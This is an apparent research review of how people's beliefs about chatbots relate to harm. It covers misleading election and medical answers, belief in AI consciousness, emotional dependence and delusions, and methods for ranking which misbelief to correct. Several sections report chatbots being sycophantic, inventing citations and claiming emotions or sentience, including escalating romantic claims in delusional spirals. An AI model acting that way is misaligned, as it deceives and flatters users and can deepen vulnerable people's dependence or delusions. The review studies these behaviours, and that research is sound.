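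If 1,000 voters each asked a chatbot one logistics question, about 59 would get an answer that could mislead them. If 80% of those followed it, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, roughly 47 people would be misled. The true number is probably lower, since many voters already know the date or would see it elsewhere, and most may use a chatbot that makes fewer errors than average. The nonprofit counted wrong answers but did not measure lost votes or ask voters how accurate they thought the chatbots were.

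### When the conversation fails

People can reach the wrong conclusion about a health problem even when the model can give the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was web search or their own knowledge.

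The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios, but only 66% to 73% of the time in conversations with participants. Participants then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, so they left out at least about half of the correct suggestions. People without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition as people with one. All the groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, and most people chose wrongly.

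The first loss came largely from missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message described only part of the problem. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models' advice also changed with small differences in wording. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but the models correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

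The second loss looks more like underreliance than overreliance, because users saw a correct suggestion and didn't use it. But the models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Users' final lists were barely better, at 38.7%, so they were poor at picking out the correct suggestions. Believing that the model was rarely wrong, or often wrong, would not have helped them choose.

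Someone who correctly believes that language models pass medical exams could still misjudge how good the advice they get from one would be. To judge that accurately, they would also need to know how well people like themselves describe symptoms to a chatbot.

The scenarios were fictional, so nobody's health suffered, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues point out that higher scores on medical tests may not carry over to real users. In their data, a model could score above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

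## Does believing that AI is conscious or cares lead to harm?

People who think a chatbot might be conscious don't seem to follow its factual advice more often than other people do. People who see a chatbot as human-like do report more emotional dependence on it, but researchers haven't shown that the belief causes the dependence. Both possible effects are worth studying whether or not these beliefs are true.

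### Trust in advice

Someone who believes a chatbot is conscious might trust it as they would a friend, and so accept its mistakes. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming tested part of this idea in summer 2024. They gave 410 US adults 40 questions each, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, participants saw a choice labelled as ChatGPT's and could change their own. The labelled choices came from people who had taken the quiz earlier. Before or after the quiz, participants rated from 1 to 100 whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences.

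Most consciousness ratings were low, with a median of 6, and 43% of participants chose 1, the lowest rating. Participants switched 58% of the time when the advice contradicted their first answer. Those who gave higher consciousness ratings switched slightly less often (r = −0.10, or about 1% shared variation). That correlation is too weak to show a negative relationship, but the data were about 50 times more likely if consciousness ratings and advice-taking were unrelated than if people who attributed more consciousness also took more advice.

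However, participants who gave higher consciousness ratings reported more trust in ChatGPT's advice in general (r = 0.25). Measuring only self-reported trust would therefore have suggested a danger that didn't appear in what people did.

Participants also rated ChatGPT on 20 mental abilities, half involving thinking, such as planning and memory, and half involving feeling, such as fear and happiness. People who rated it higher on thinking took its advice much more often, while those who rated it higher on feeling took it slightly less often. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming suggest that people may expect an emotional machine to be volatile or biased. Higher ratings of consciousness went with higher ratings of both kinds of ability, so the two tendencies may partly cancel out.

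The experiment measured how often people took advice, not whether they relied on it too much. The advice was right 62.5% of the time and participants' first answers were right 62.7% of the time, so switching made almost no difference to their scores. The questions were also about country populations, where an adviser's feelings hardly matter. The researchers point out that an adviser's capacity for emotion may matter more when people want advice about relationships or mental health.

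### Dependence on human-like chatbots

OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). That would be about 1.35 million of the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported in February 2026. The estimate doesn't show what those users believe about ChatGPT.

Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, surveyed 666 adults in China who used AI companions, chatbots designed for continuing emotional conversation. They recruited them through companion users' groups on social media. Among people who were equally lonely and whose companions met their psychological needs equally well, those one standard deviation higher on anthropomorphism scored 0.385 standard deviations higher on dependence. (The standard deviation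 is a measure of how much people's scores vary.)

Some of that link may come from the wording of the questions. One anthropomorphism item was about feeling that the companion "truly cares about me", and one dependence item was "I feel that my AI companion really understands me as a person". Someone who agreed with one would probably agree with the other, even if they could stop using the app. The dependence items about failing to cut down and those about emotional closeness also had an estimated correlation of 0.9998. Attachment and loss of control are different, so a correlation this close to 1 suggests that many people were answering from a general feeling about their companion.

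The survey included no question about consciousness, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that dependence could lead people to see a companion as human-like.

Dependence is hard to measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 young American adults who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who described themselves as dependent on AI didn't score as dependent on existing scales. Participants mostly associated dependence with constant use, saving time and handing over tasks, which may have little to do with companionship.

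Signs of dependence are also much more common than visible harm. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) read 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion services Character.AI and Replika, excluding role-play stories. They found at least one sign of dependence, such as repeatedly seeking comfort from the chatbot, in 63.2% of conversations, and evidence of harm to the user or their relationships in 10.5%. The true rate of harm may be higher, since transcripts can miss harm that happens outside the chat. Even so, a safeguard that reacted to every sign of dependence would interrupt many people whose conversations show no harm.

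### Four weeks with a chatbot

Surveys like these can't show how a human-like chatbot affects its users. A 28-day randomized trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI comes closer. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a format (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

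Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those who heard either voice reported less dependence than those who typed, and the gap was larger for the engaging voice. If a human-like manner caused dependence, the engaging voice should have produced the most. But the engaging voice also led people to talk longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, and people who spent longer were lonelier and more dependent. Comparing people who spent equal time also undoes some of the randomization, because someone who chats for six minutes by text may differ from someone who does so by voice.

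Participants rated their impressions of the chatbot at the end. Those who trusted it more were more dependent on it (a coefficient of 0.13), and the link was weaker for those who thought it shared their emotions (0.04). Those who thought it noticed and cared about their bad moods socialized slightly more with other people. The researchers treat these results as ideas for future studies because they didn't control what participants believed. They also had no group without a chatbot, so they can't say whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall.

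In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) added a pattern of numbers to the internal calculations of Llama, an openly available language model from Meta, to make it act as if it wanted a relationship. It joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have life experiences and showed interest in the user. Subtracting the pattern made it formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five settings for a short conversation every weekday for four weeks.

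The table compares the relationship-seeking settings with the distant ones. All four measures run from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations had ended | +6 points |
| Feeling that the AI understood them | +10 points |
| Impression that AI assistants seem conscious | +11 points |
| Belief that AI assistants really are conscious or have feelings | +5 points |

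Most participants still thought that AI wasn't conscious. In a separate study of 1,506 people who each had a single session with a chatbot, the chatbot's manner had no detectable effect on this belief a month later, so the belief seems to change only with repeated contact.

Relationship-seeking chatbots didn't measurably damage mental health in a four-week study by Kirk and colleagues. Depression, anxiety and general wellbeing scores were the same for people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot and people who used a distant one, and loneliness and social contact barely differed. But 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles the early stages of addiction. The researchers estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used the relationship-seeking version instead of the distant one. The pattern isn't a diagnosis,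 and four weeks may be too short for serious harm to appear in a general sample.

### What people want from a chatbot

People's reasons for using AI may predict problematic use better than their beliefs about what AI is. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) asked 114 US adults in August 2024 how much they used AI to escape stress, relieve loneliness, be entertained and get things done. A year later, the researchers measured problematic use, meaning use that a person struggles to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. People one standard deviation higher in overall motivation scored 0.37 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5. People who had reported any use of AI for company or escape scored about half a point higher than those who had reported none.

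Using AI to manage feelings and get through difficulties accounted for 77% of the association between social motives and problematic use, compared with 22% for how often people used AI. But the researchers measured this emotional use at the same time as problematic use, so they can't tell which came first.

Some of these 2024 motives may also have been early symptoms of problematic use, which the study didn't measure at the start. Only seven people scored above the midpoint of the scale. The people at greatest risk may be missing, because 74% of the 35 original participants who didn't complete the follow-up had a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who did.

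People's motives for using AI could explain why anthropomorphism and dependence go together. Someone who uses a chatbot for company has a reason to see it as a companion and to keep coming back, even if neither causes the other. Suh and colleagues didn't include beliefs about consciousness in their analysis, so it can't show whether those beliefs help predict dependence once we know why someone uses AI.

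### The most severe cases

The Human Line Project, a support group, collects accounts of mental health harm linked to chatbots. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 of these reports, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, friends and partners. Pairs of raters with clinical experience judged that 102 described delusions. The most common theme, found in 47 of them, was a belief that the AI was conscious. Across all 185 reports, 39 people had gone into hospital and 31 had lost a job. Four reports from relatives or friends described a suicide.

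Like the court cases about invented citations, these reports leave out people who held the belief and came to no harm, so they can't show how much it raises the risk. A comparison group of similar chatbot users who had not developed delusions would allow a rougher estimate:

odds ratio = (47 ÷ 55) ÷ (believers ÷ non-believers in the comparison group)

If 10 in 100 of the comparison group held the belief, the odds ratio would be about 7.7, suggesting a strong link. If 46 in 100 did, the ratio would be 1, meaning no link. The result would depend heavily on how strongly people had to hold the belief to be counted, since 57% of participants in the advice experiment gave ChatGPT more than the lowest rating.

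Even a well-chosen comparison group wouldn't solve the problem, because the reports are not typical of people who come to harm. The form for relatives and friends included the question, "Did they express that the AI was conscious, alive, or a real person?" That may help explain why 46% of their reports mentioned the belief, compared with 17% of first-hand reports. People experiencing a delusion may also leave the belief out because they don't see it as a problem. The raters often disagreed about whether a report described a delusion (a kappa of 0.52), and an unusual belief about a chatbot may itself have influenced that judgement.

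Other research on severe cases is limited. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles, of which 36 were about dependence and seven, mainly theoretical, were about delusions or psychosis.

### What causes what?

The simplest explanation is that the belief causes the attachment. Someone who believes a chatbot has feelings may think its affection is real and that leaving it might hurt it. The Chinese survey fits this explanation, and so does the UK trial, in which attachment and belief both rose.

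Belief in AI consciousness is unlikely to have caused all of the extra sadness. Relationship-seeking chatbots raised that belief by 4.9 points and sadness at the end of the week by 6.0. If the extra sadness came entirely from the belief, and in proportion to it, each point of belief would add about 1.2 points of sadness, and going from complete disbelief to complete certainty would add more than 120 points on a 100-point scale. The impression that AI *seems* conscious rose by 11 points, so it could account for more of the sadness. Users may respond to that impression even if they believe the AI isn't conscious.

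Belief that AI is conscious rose steadily from the chatbot's most distant setting to its most relationship-seeking one. Attachment instead peaked at a moderate setting, perhaps because the most relationship-seeking version put people off.

Attachment or emotional need could instead produce the belief. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to talk about either their personal lives or UK politics, and the impression that AI is conscious was 5.4 points stronger among those who talked about their personal lives. So confiding in a chatbot, or the way it responds to confidences, can make it seem more conscious. In the advice experiment, people who often used companion apps such as Replika gave ChatGPT higher consciousness ratings, while frequent users of ordinary chatbots didn't. Using companion apps may produce the belief, or people who already hold it may find the apps more appealing.

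The evidence that loneliness comes first is weaker. In the American follow-up study, loneliness in 2024 was almost unrelated to problematic use a year later (r = 0.03), though people with problematic use were lonelier by then. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

A third possibility is that the chatbot causes both the belief and the attachment. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people whose delusions had grown while they talked to chatbots. All of them treated the chatbot as sentient and expressed a bond with it. In all but one person's logs, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it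 was sentient.

Flattery may also contribute. Kirk and colleagues tested their chatbot across a wider range of settings than the trial used. Its score for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rose from 37% at the most distant setting to 89% at the most relationship-seeking. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of claiming feelings from the effect of agreeing with the user. In the support group's reports, most of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, but Morrin and colleagues point out that the timing of the harms may simply reflect growing use.

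Illness could also explain the severe cases. A developing psychotic disorder might lead someone to believe that a chatbot is alive and also cause them to lose friends and a job. Of the people who reported their own experiences, 55% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. Relatives and friends suspected a new illness in 59% of the cases they reported, but this is hard to check because their form didn't ask about earlier diagnoses.

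These explanations can all apply to the same person. A lonely user might write something affectionate, receive a claim of love in return, believe it a little more, and write again. The chatbot's behaviour is the best-supported cause, because the UK researchers varied it at random and both belief and attachment changed as a result. Nobody has comparable evidence for the severe cases.

### What people gain from companions

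Some people benefit from relationships with chatbots. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, reviewed the evidence using theories of human relationships. They concluded that chatbots can make people feel supported and connected, and some Replika users reported changing their habits on their chatbot's advice. Most of the studies were small and used volunteers who already liked the product. Smith and colleagues note that a chatbot has no real needs, so users miss the benefits of making sacrifices for a partner.

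Seeing a chatbot as human-like may contribute to its benefits. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who attributed more consciousness and agency to chatbots often reported better social health and less loneliness. Liu and colleagues cite a large Japanese study that linked using AI companions to higher wellbeing, most strongly among the loneliest people. Like most of the evidence of harm, these findings are correlational.

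The UK trial tested for a benefit directly and found a small one. Relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than distant ones did, but the advantage shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. The researchers think this may be a missed benefit rather than harm, because emotional health stayed about the same in the first group and improved in the second.

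### How to separate the explanations

A better trial would vary what a chatbot claims about its feelings separately from how warm it is. Chatbot users would all have the same model for several months. For half of them, it would claim to have feelings when the subject came up, and for the other half it would explain that training shapes what it writes about feelings. Within each half, some people would get a warm version and others a neutral one. A separate group would use no chatbot. Researchers would measure belief and attachment every week. Testing a reminder that the chatbot isn't human would be less informative if the reminder also made the conversation colder.

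| If this explanation is right | Changing only the claims about feelings | Changing only the warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Belief causes attachment | Belief changes first, then attachment | Attachment changes only if belief does |
| Attachment causes belief | Attachment stays the same | Attachment changes first, then belief |
| The chatbot's manner causes both | Attachment stays the same | Both change, neither consistently first |

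The researchers would also have to check that the two changes stayed separate, since users may take warmth as a sign that the AI has feelings. Asking participants about their motives, loneliness and mental health before the trial would let the researchers see whether some people respond more strongly than others. They should measure sleep, work and time with other people, as well as comfort and relief from loneliness. Otherwise they might count a harmless friendship as harm, or miss a benefit.

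No trial of this size could settle the question of delusions. If 1 in 10,000 users developed them over a year, a trial with 2,000 people would produce an average of 0.2 cases, and researchers couldn't ethically assign vulnerable people to a chatbot they expected to make them ill. A practical alternative is to follow a very large number of users who agree to share their chat logs and medical records, and to record their beliefs and diagnoses before problems appear. With a million users, the same rate would produce about 100 cases a year. Researchers could then see whether users believed the AI was conscious or cared about them before their first symptoms, and whether the chatbot had encouraged that belief.

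## Which belief would be worth correcting first?

The first belief to correct is the one whose correction would prevent the most harm. That depends on how many people hold it, how much it raises their risk, and how many of them a safeguard can persuade. Researchers have rough figures for the first and almost none for the other two, so the method is easiest to explain with invented numbers.

### Two invented beliefs

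The relative risk (RR) of a belief is the risk of harm among people who hold it, divided by the risk among people who don't. If 6 in 1,000 holders come to harm in a year and 1 in 1,000 other people do, the relative risk is 6. The attributable fraction combines the relative risk with p, the share of people who hold the belief:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + p(RR − 1))

This is the share of the harm that would disappear if nobody held the belief, provided the belief causes the extra risk. If the risk for people who don't hold the belief is set to 1, the bottom of the formula is the average risk for everyone, and the top is the part the belief adds. In *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction*, Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) credit the formula to Morton Levin, who used it to estimate how much lung cancer is caused by smoking.

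Suppose 45% of people hold belief A, with a relative risk of 1.3, and 5% hold belief B, with a relative risk of 6. B accounts for more of the harm. Among 100,000 people, 30 of the 5,000 who hold B come to harm, as do 95 of the 95,000 who don't. Without the belief, 5 of those 30 would have come to harm, so B accounts for 25 of the 125 cases, or 20%.

Now suppose a safeguard can correct 30% of the people who hold A but only 5% of those who hold B, perhaps because B matters more to them.

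| | Belief A | Belief B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who hold it | 45% | 5% |
| Relative risk | 1.3 | 6 |
| Attributable fraction | 12% | 20% |
| Share of holders corrected | 30% | 5% |
| Share of all harm prevented | 3.6% | 1.0% |

The order reverses. B would be the better target only if its safeguard could correct more than about 18% of holders.

Epidemiologists call the figure in the last row an impact fraction. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* recommends it because attributable fractions make interventions look too promising. Few interventions remove a risk factor completely, and removing it may not eliminate the added risk. Former smokers, for example, may still have a higher risk than people who never smoked. Similarly, a user who learns that a chatbot doesn't look up every answer may keep the habit of not checking, and then even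 3.6% would be too high.

Mild influences that reach many people have had more total effect than strong ones that reach few. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated how 13,206 links affected Americans' intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced those intentions more per view, but unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccines had 46 times the total effect because far more people saw them. More than 50 million users saw one factual *Chicago Tribune* story about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, while all the flagged links together got 8.7 million views, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. The study modelled effects on intentions and didn't count actual vaccinations.

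### When only half the link is causal

People who hold a belief may come to harm for reasons other than the belief. If half of the extra harm among holders of A and B has another cause, such as loneliness or haste, the attributable fractions halve, to 6% for A and 10% for B. The safeguard for A then prevents 1.8% of the harm and the safeguard for B prevents 0.5%, so A is still the better target.

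The two links are unlikely to be equally weak, though. Suppose being in a hurry doubles a person's risk, and 56% of people who hold A are usually in a hurry, compared with 20% of everyone else. That would produce a relative risk of 1.3 (1.56 ÷ 1.20) even if A caused no harm. A factor like this could fully explain a relative risk of 6 only if it raised the risk at least sixfold. If B causes all of the extra harm among people who hold it, and A causes less than about 28% of the extra harm among people who hold A, then B is the better belief to correct first.

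Correcting for other causes can introduce a new error. Researchers often estimate a causal relative risk and put it into Levin's formula, but Ferguson and colleagues show that this gives the wrong answer when other causes are involved. In the example, people who hold B have 6 times the normal risk and would have 3.5 times the normal risk without the belief, so the causal relative risk is 6 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.7. Levin's formula then gives an attributable fraction of 3.4%, but the true figure is 10%. For A it gives 5.5%, close to the true 5.9%. Ranking by these results would wrongly put A above B, even before considering how many people a safeguard can correct.

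The formula fails because it treats people who hold B as if they would otherwise be at average risk. An alternative from the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen starts from the people who came to harm:

attributable fraction = share of harmed people who hold the belief × (causal RR − 1) ÷ causal RR

For B, 30 of the 125 harmed people hold the belief, and 24% × 0.42 is the correct 10%.

### The cost of distrust

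A safeguard can also make people reject correct answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and a warning leads users to reject an additional 10% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. They catch 10 more errors but reject 18 more correct answers. The warning is worth having only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.8 times as much damage as rejecting a right one, which is very likely for court citations and doubtful for film trivia.

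The same problem arises with news. *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022) models people who accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation, when misinformation makes up 5% of what they see. Persuading everyone to reject all misinformation would remove 1.5 accepted falsehoods per 100 items. The paper's measure counts each accepted truth as +1 and each accepted falsehood as −1, so raising acceptance of reliable news from 60% to about 61.6% would do as much good. (The paper's simulations put the break-even rise at one percentage point.) Chatbots may differ, since some are wrong much more often than 5% of the time, and a single error can do serious harm.

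Safeguards can make people distrust good advice, although the evidence is limited. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three safeguards on people answering logic questions with advice from a language model. Two of them, highlighting uncertain words and implying the answer without stating it, reduced reliance on bad advice. They also seemed to reduce reliance on good advice, but that drop was not statistically significant. The third, a plain disclaimer, did better on the logic questions. In a second task, estimating quantities from images, none of the three clearly improved people's judgement about when to rely on the advice.

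### Ranking real beliefs

Nobody has measured the relative risk of any belief about AI. The screening method, a shortcut from vaccine research, could provide a first estimate. It compares the share of vaccinated people among the sick with the share in the whole population. *Estimation of COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness against infections and severe outcomes* notes that the method requires no vaccination records for people who were not infected. To apply it to a belief, researchers would need only a register of harms and a survey.

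The belief that AI is conscious appeared in 47 of the 102 delusion cases that Morrin and colleagues identified, while 20% of Americans in the 2021–2023 survey thought current AI was sentient. The odds of holding the belief are about 3.4 times higher among the reported cases than among survey respondents (47 ÷ 55, divided by 20 ÷ 80). For a rare harm, this odds ratio is close to the relative risk. If the whole link were causal, about 33% of cases would be attributable to the belief, by Miettinen's formula.

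Acting on that number would be a mistake. The survey covered Americans in general, most of whom had not yet used chatbots, so it is a poor comparison for people who chose to report a harm. Experts also disagree about whether AI could be conscious, so a safeguard could only address beliefs about related questions that have answers, such as why chatbots write about feelings.

The belief that a chatbot finds its answers somewhere, and so can't cite a source that doesn't exist, is probably a better first target. It is false, court records show how it can lead to harm, and the related database belief seems to be common. A correction could be as simple as a line of text beside a citation. The main doubt is about the relative risk, because people who know that chatbots invent sources often fail to check too. If they check no more often than anyone else, correcting the belief will prevent no harm.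 It is also unknown what share of the people who hold the belief a safeguard can correct. Medicine has a long record of correcting specific false beliefs, so it is the best place to look for a realistic figure.

### Individuals or everyone?

A company could try to find the people at risk and help only them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, but warns that the figure may change materially as its methods improve. Attachment is neither a belief nor a harm in itself, but the estimate shows how hard it is to identify a rare group.

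A screen's accuracy depends on its sensitivity, the share of affected people it flags, and its specificity, the share of unaffected people it does not flag. Assume a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Of 100,000 users, 150 are attached, and the screen flags 120 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,850, which is 4,993 people. Only 2.3% of the people it flags are attached. The table shows how this changes with specificity.

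| Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 4,993 | 2.3% |
| 99% | 120 | 999 | 10.7% |
| 99.9% | 120 | 100 | 55% |

OpenAI makes a similar comparison with tests for rare diseases, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones even when they are very accurate. OpenAI's detector may be far more specific than 95%. If the 0.15% is the share of users the detector flagged, it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 0.15% of users. But OpenAI didn't publish the detector's error rates with the estimate. Any figure for sensitivity would also be hard to check, because existing dependence scales can miss people who describe themselves as dependent.

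With 900 million weekly users, the screen in the first row would flag about 46 million people a week. Spending two minutes reviewing each one would take about 38,000 full-time staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that already can't keep up with disturbing messages. Acting on every flag without review would make sense only if the good done by helping one attached person were more than 42 times the harm done by bothering one unattached person. A gentle link to more information might pass that test, but a call to a relative would not.

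OpenAI uses a more cautious version for self-harm. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name someone the company may alert. Software detects a possible crisis, trained staff review it, and the alert gives a general reason without any of the conversation. A second check can improve accuracy a lot. If reviewers kept 90% of the first screen's correct flags and rejected 95% of its false ones, about 30% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the feature can't help people who never turn it on.

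Treating everyone alike avoids the need for a screen. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, called this the population strategy, and called treating only the people at high risk the high-risk strategy. He argued that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. For example, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but they had 78% of all babies and so 51% of those with the condition. Mothers aged 40 or over had the highest risk but only 13% of the cases.

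Rose's argument also implies that relative risk misses a cause to which everyone is equally exposed. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing smokers with each other would find who is most susceptible to lung cancer, but not that cigarettes cause it. Similarly, if every user gets the same warm, agreeable chatbot, comparing users will show who is lonely, but not how the chatbot's manner affects them. The UK trial of relationship-seeking chatbots could detect that effect because the researchers varied the manner.

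The population strategy also has a weakness, which Rose called the prevention paradox. A measure can help the population a great deal while offering little to each person. A five-second reminder shown once a week to 900 million people would take up 1.25 million hours a week. Most of those people would have been fine without it and may learn to ignore it.

For many misconceptions, a company could base safeguards on the situation instead of the user. Software can detect when a reply contains a court citation but no search ran, and show a reminder to check the citation. This requires no judgement about who the user is or what they believe, and most users would rarely see the reminder.

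### The data, and what they cost in privacy

To replace the invented numbers, researchers need to ask people what they believe about chatbots and then observe how they use one. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, in The New York Times, reports that OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and compared their answers with features of their conversations. The heaviest users' conversations sometimes included pet names and talk of AI consciousness. A similar study could, for example, ask people whether a chatbot can invent a source and then count how often they open the sources it cites.

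Researchers also need harm registers that record the belief the same way in every case. Morrin and colleagues caution that an outcome may have occurred even if a report doesn't mention it, because the form had no systematic protocol. The support group removed identifying details before sending its reports to the researchers, who received no contact information. This protected people describing painful experiences, but it also kept the researchers from matching the reports to chat logs or asking follow-up questions.

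Linking these records would create a list of users who are lonely, who trust a chatbot too easily or who think it loves them. A company could use the list to protect them, or to sell subscriptions to the people least able to refuse. Wrongly flagging someone also harms their privacy, because it puts a guess about their mental state on file. It would help to get users' consent and to have an independent body link the records, give the company only group totals and delete the links afterwards. But people who consent may differ from those who refuse, which would make the results less representative.

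The strongest evidence would come from trials that randomly assign the correction, but they would have to be very large to measure serious harm directly. If 1 in 1,000 users came to harm each year, a trial would need about 12 million people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 3.6% reduction from correcting belief A. Enrolling only people who hold A would cut that to about 3 million per group. Smaller trials could measure a common step on the way to harm, such as accepting an invented citation.

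Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy: acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for proof can leave people exposed. If a correction is inexpensive, a company can largely avoid the dilemma by releasing it to a random half of its users first. This trial would also need less personal data than a linked study, because the company could compare total counts for the two halves and survey an anonymous sample from each about the belief, without building individual profiles.

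## Did health programmes work better when aimed at measured gaps?

Health programmes that tailor advice to an assessment of each person help a few more people in every hundred than sending nothing. Their advantage over ordinary leaflets is much less certain, because people who got tailored advice often got more letters as well. Programmes that raise knowledge often leave behaviour unchanged, so safeguards that rely on correcting a belief about AI may not change behaviour either.

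### How tailoring works

For most of the twentieth century, printed health advice meant one leaflet for everyone. Kreuter, Strecher and Glassman argued in *One size does not fit all* (1999) that such leaflets can't address each reader's needs and concerns. By then, computers had made it practical to collect information from each person and tailor the advice to it.

*How lay health workers tailor in effective health behaviour change interventions* (Hodgins, Gnich and colleagues, 2016) quotes two standard definitions of tailoring, and both require information about the individual. A leaflet that every pregnant smoker receives is targeted at a group. It would be tailored only if each woman's answers to questions decided what she read.

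A system for English general practices, which Sutton, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *Study protocol for iQuit in Practice*, describe, goes through four steps:

1. Assess the person. A nurse asks a smoker 30 questions, about matters such as how much they smoke, why they want to stop, whether they live with other smokers and when they find it hardest to resist a cigarette.
2. Select the messages. A computer program applies rules to the answers. A simple rule might add a paragraph about asking a partner to smoke outside if the person lives with a smoker.
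3. Deliver them. The nurse prints a report of about three pages and hands it over during the appointment.
4. Follow up. For 90 days the smoker gets up to two text messages a day. Two of the messages ask about smoking, and the replies affect what comes next. A smoker who is tempted or has lapsed can text HELP or SLIP and get an immediate answer.

The program can write more than 3.3 billion different reports, though 32 independent yes-or-no choices would produce even more. Its questions are mostly about habits, motives and circumstances, and few of them would reveal a false belief. Trials of systems like this one therefore test the effect of fitting advice to people's lives, and provide only indirect evidence about the effect of correcting their mistakes.

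### How many more people in a hundred?

Noar, Benac and Harris (2007), in *Does tailoring matter?*, pooled 57 studies of tailored printed materials with 58,454 participants. The average correlation between getting tailored materials and changing behaviour was 0.074. That means about seven more people in every hundred change if half would have changed anyway, and three or four more if only 14 in a hundred would have.

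Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi (2010), in *A meta-analysis of computer-tailored interventions for health behavior change*, pooled 88 programmes on smoking, exercise, diet and mammograms. On average, 20% of smokers in the tailored groups had quit at the last follow-up, compared with 14% in the comparison groups, according to Sutton and colleagues. For mammograms, the figures were 56% and 50%, according to *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* (Cherian, Warlen and colleagues, 2025). The effects shrank after the programmes ended, but they lasted better in programmes that assessed people repeatedly than in those that assessed them once.

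These averages combine studies whose comparison groups received nothing with studies that gave them generic advice. Only the second kind can show that the tailoring helped, and Noar and colleagues found that the size of the effect depended on the comparison.

The most careful separation of the effect of tailoring from the effect of extra mailings comes from Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical trials. An earlier version of its review of printed materials for quitting smoking suggested that tailored materials worked better than generic ones. The 2019 version, summarized in *Do printed self-help materials help people to quit smoking?*, split the trials of tailored materials by whether both groups had received the same number of mailings. The last column of the table assumes that 6 in 100 smokers quit for at least six months with no materials and 7 in 100 do with generic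 ones.

| Smokers received | Compared with | Relative chance of quitting | Extra quitters per 100 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic materials | Nothing | 1.19 | 1.1 (0.2 to 2.2) |
| Tailored materials | No materials | 1.34 | 2.0 (1.1 to 3.1) |
| Tailored materials, more mailings | Generic materials, fewer mailings | 1.42 | 2.9 (1.4 to 4.8) |
| Tailored materials | Generic materials, same number of mailings | 1.07 | 0.5 (−0.8 to 2.1) |

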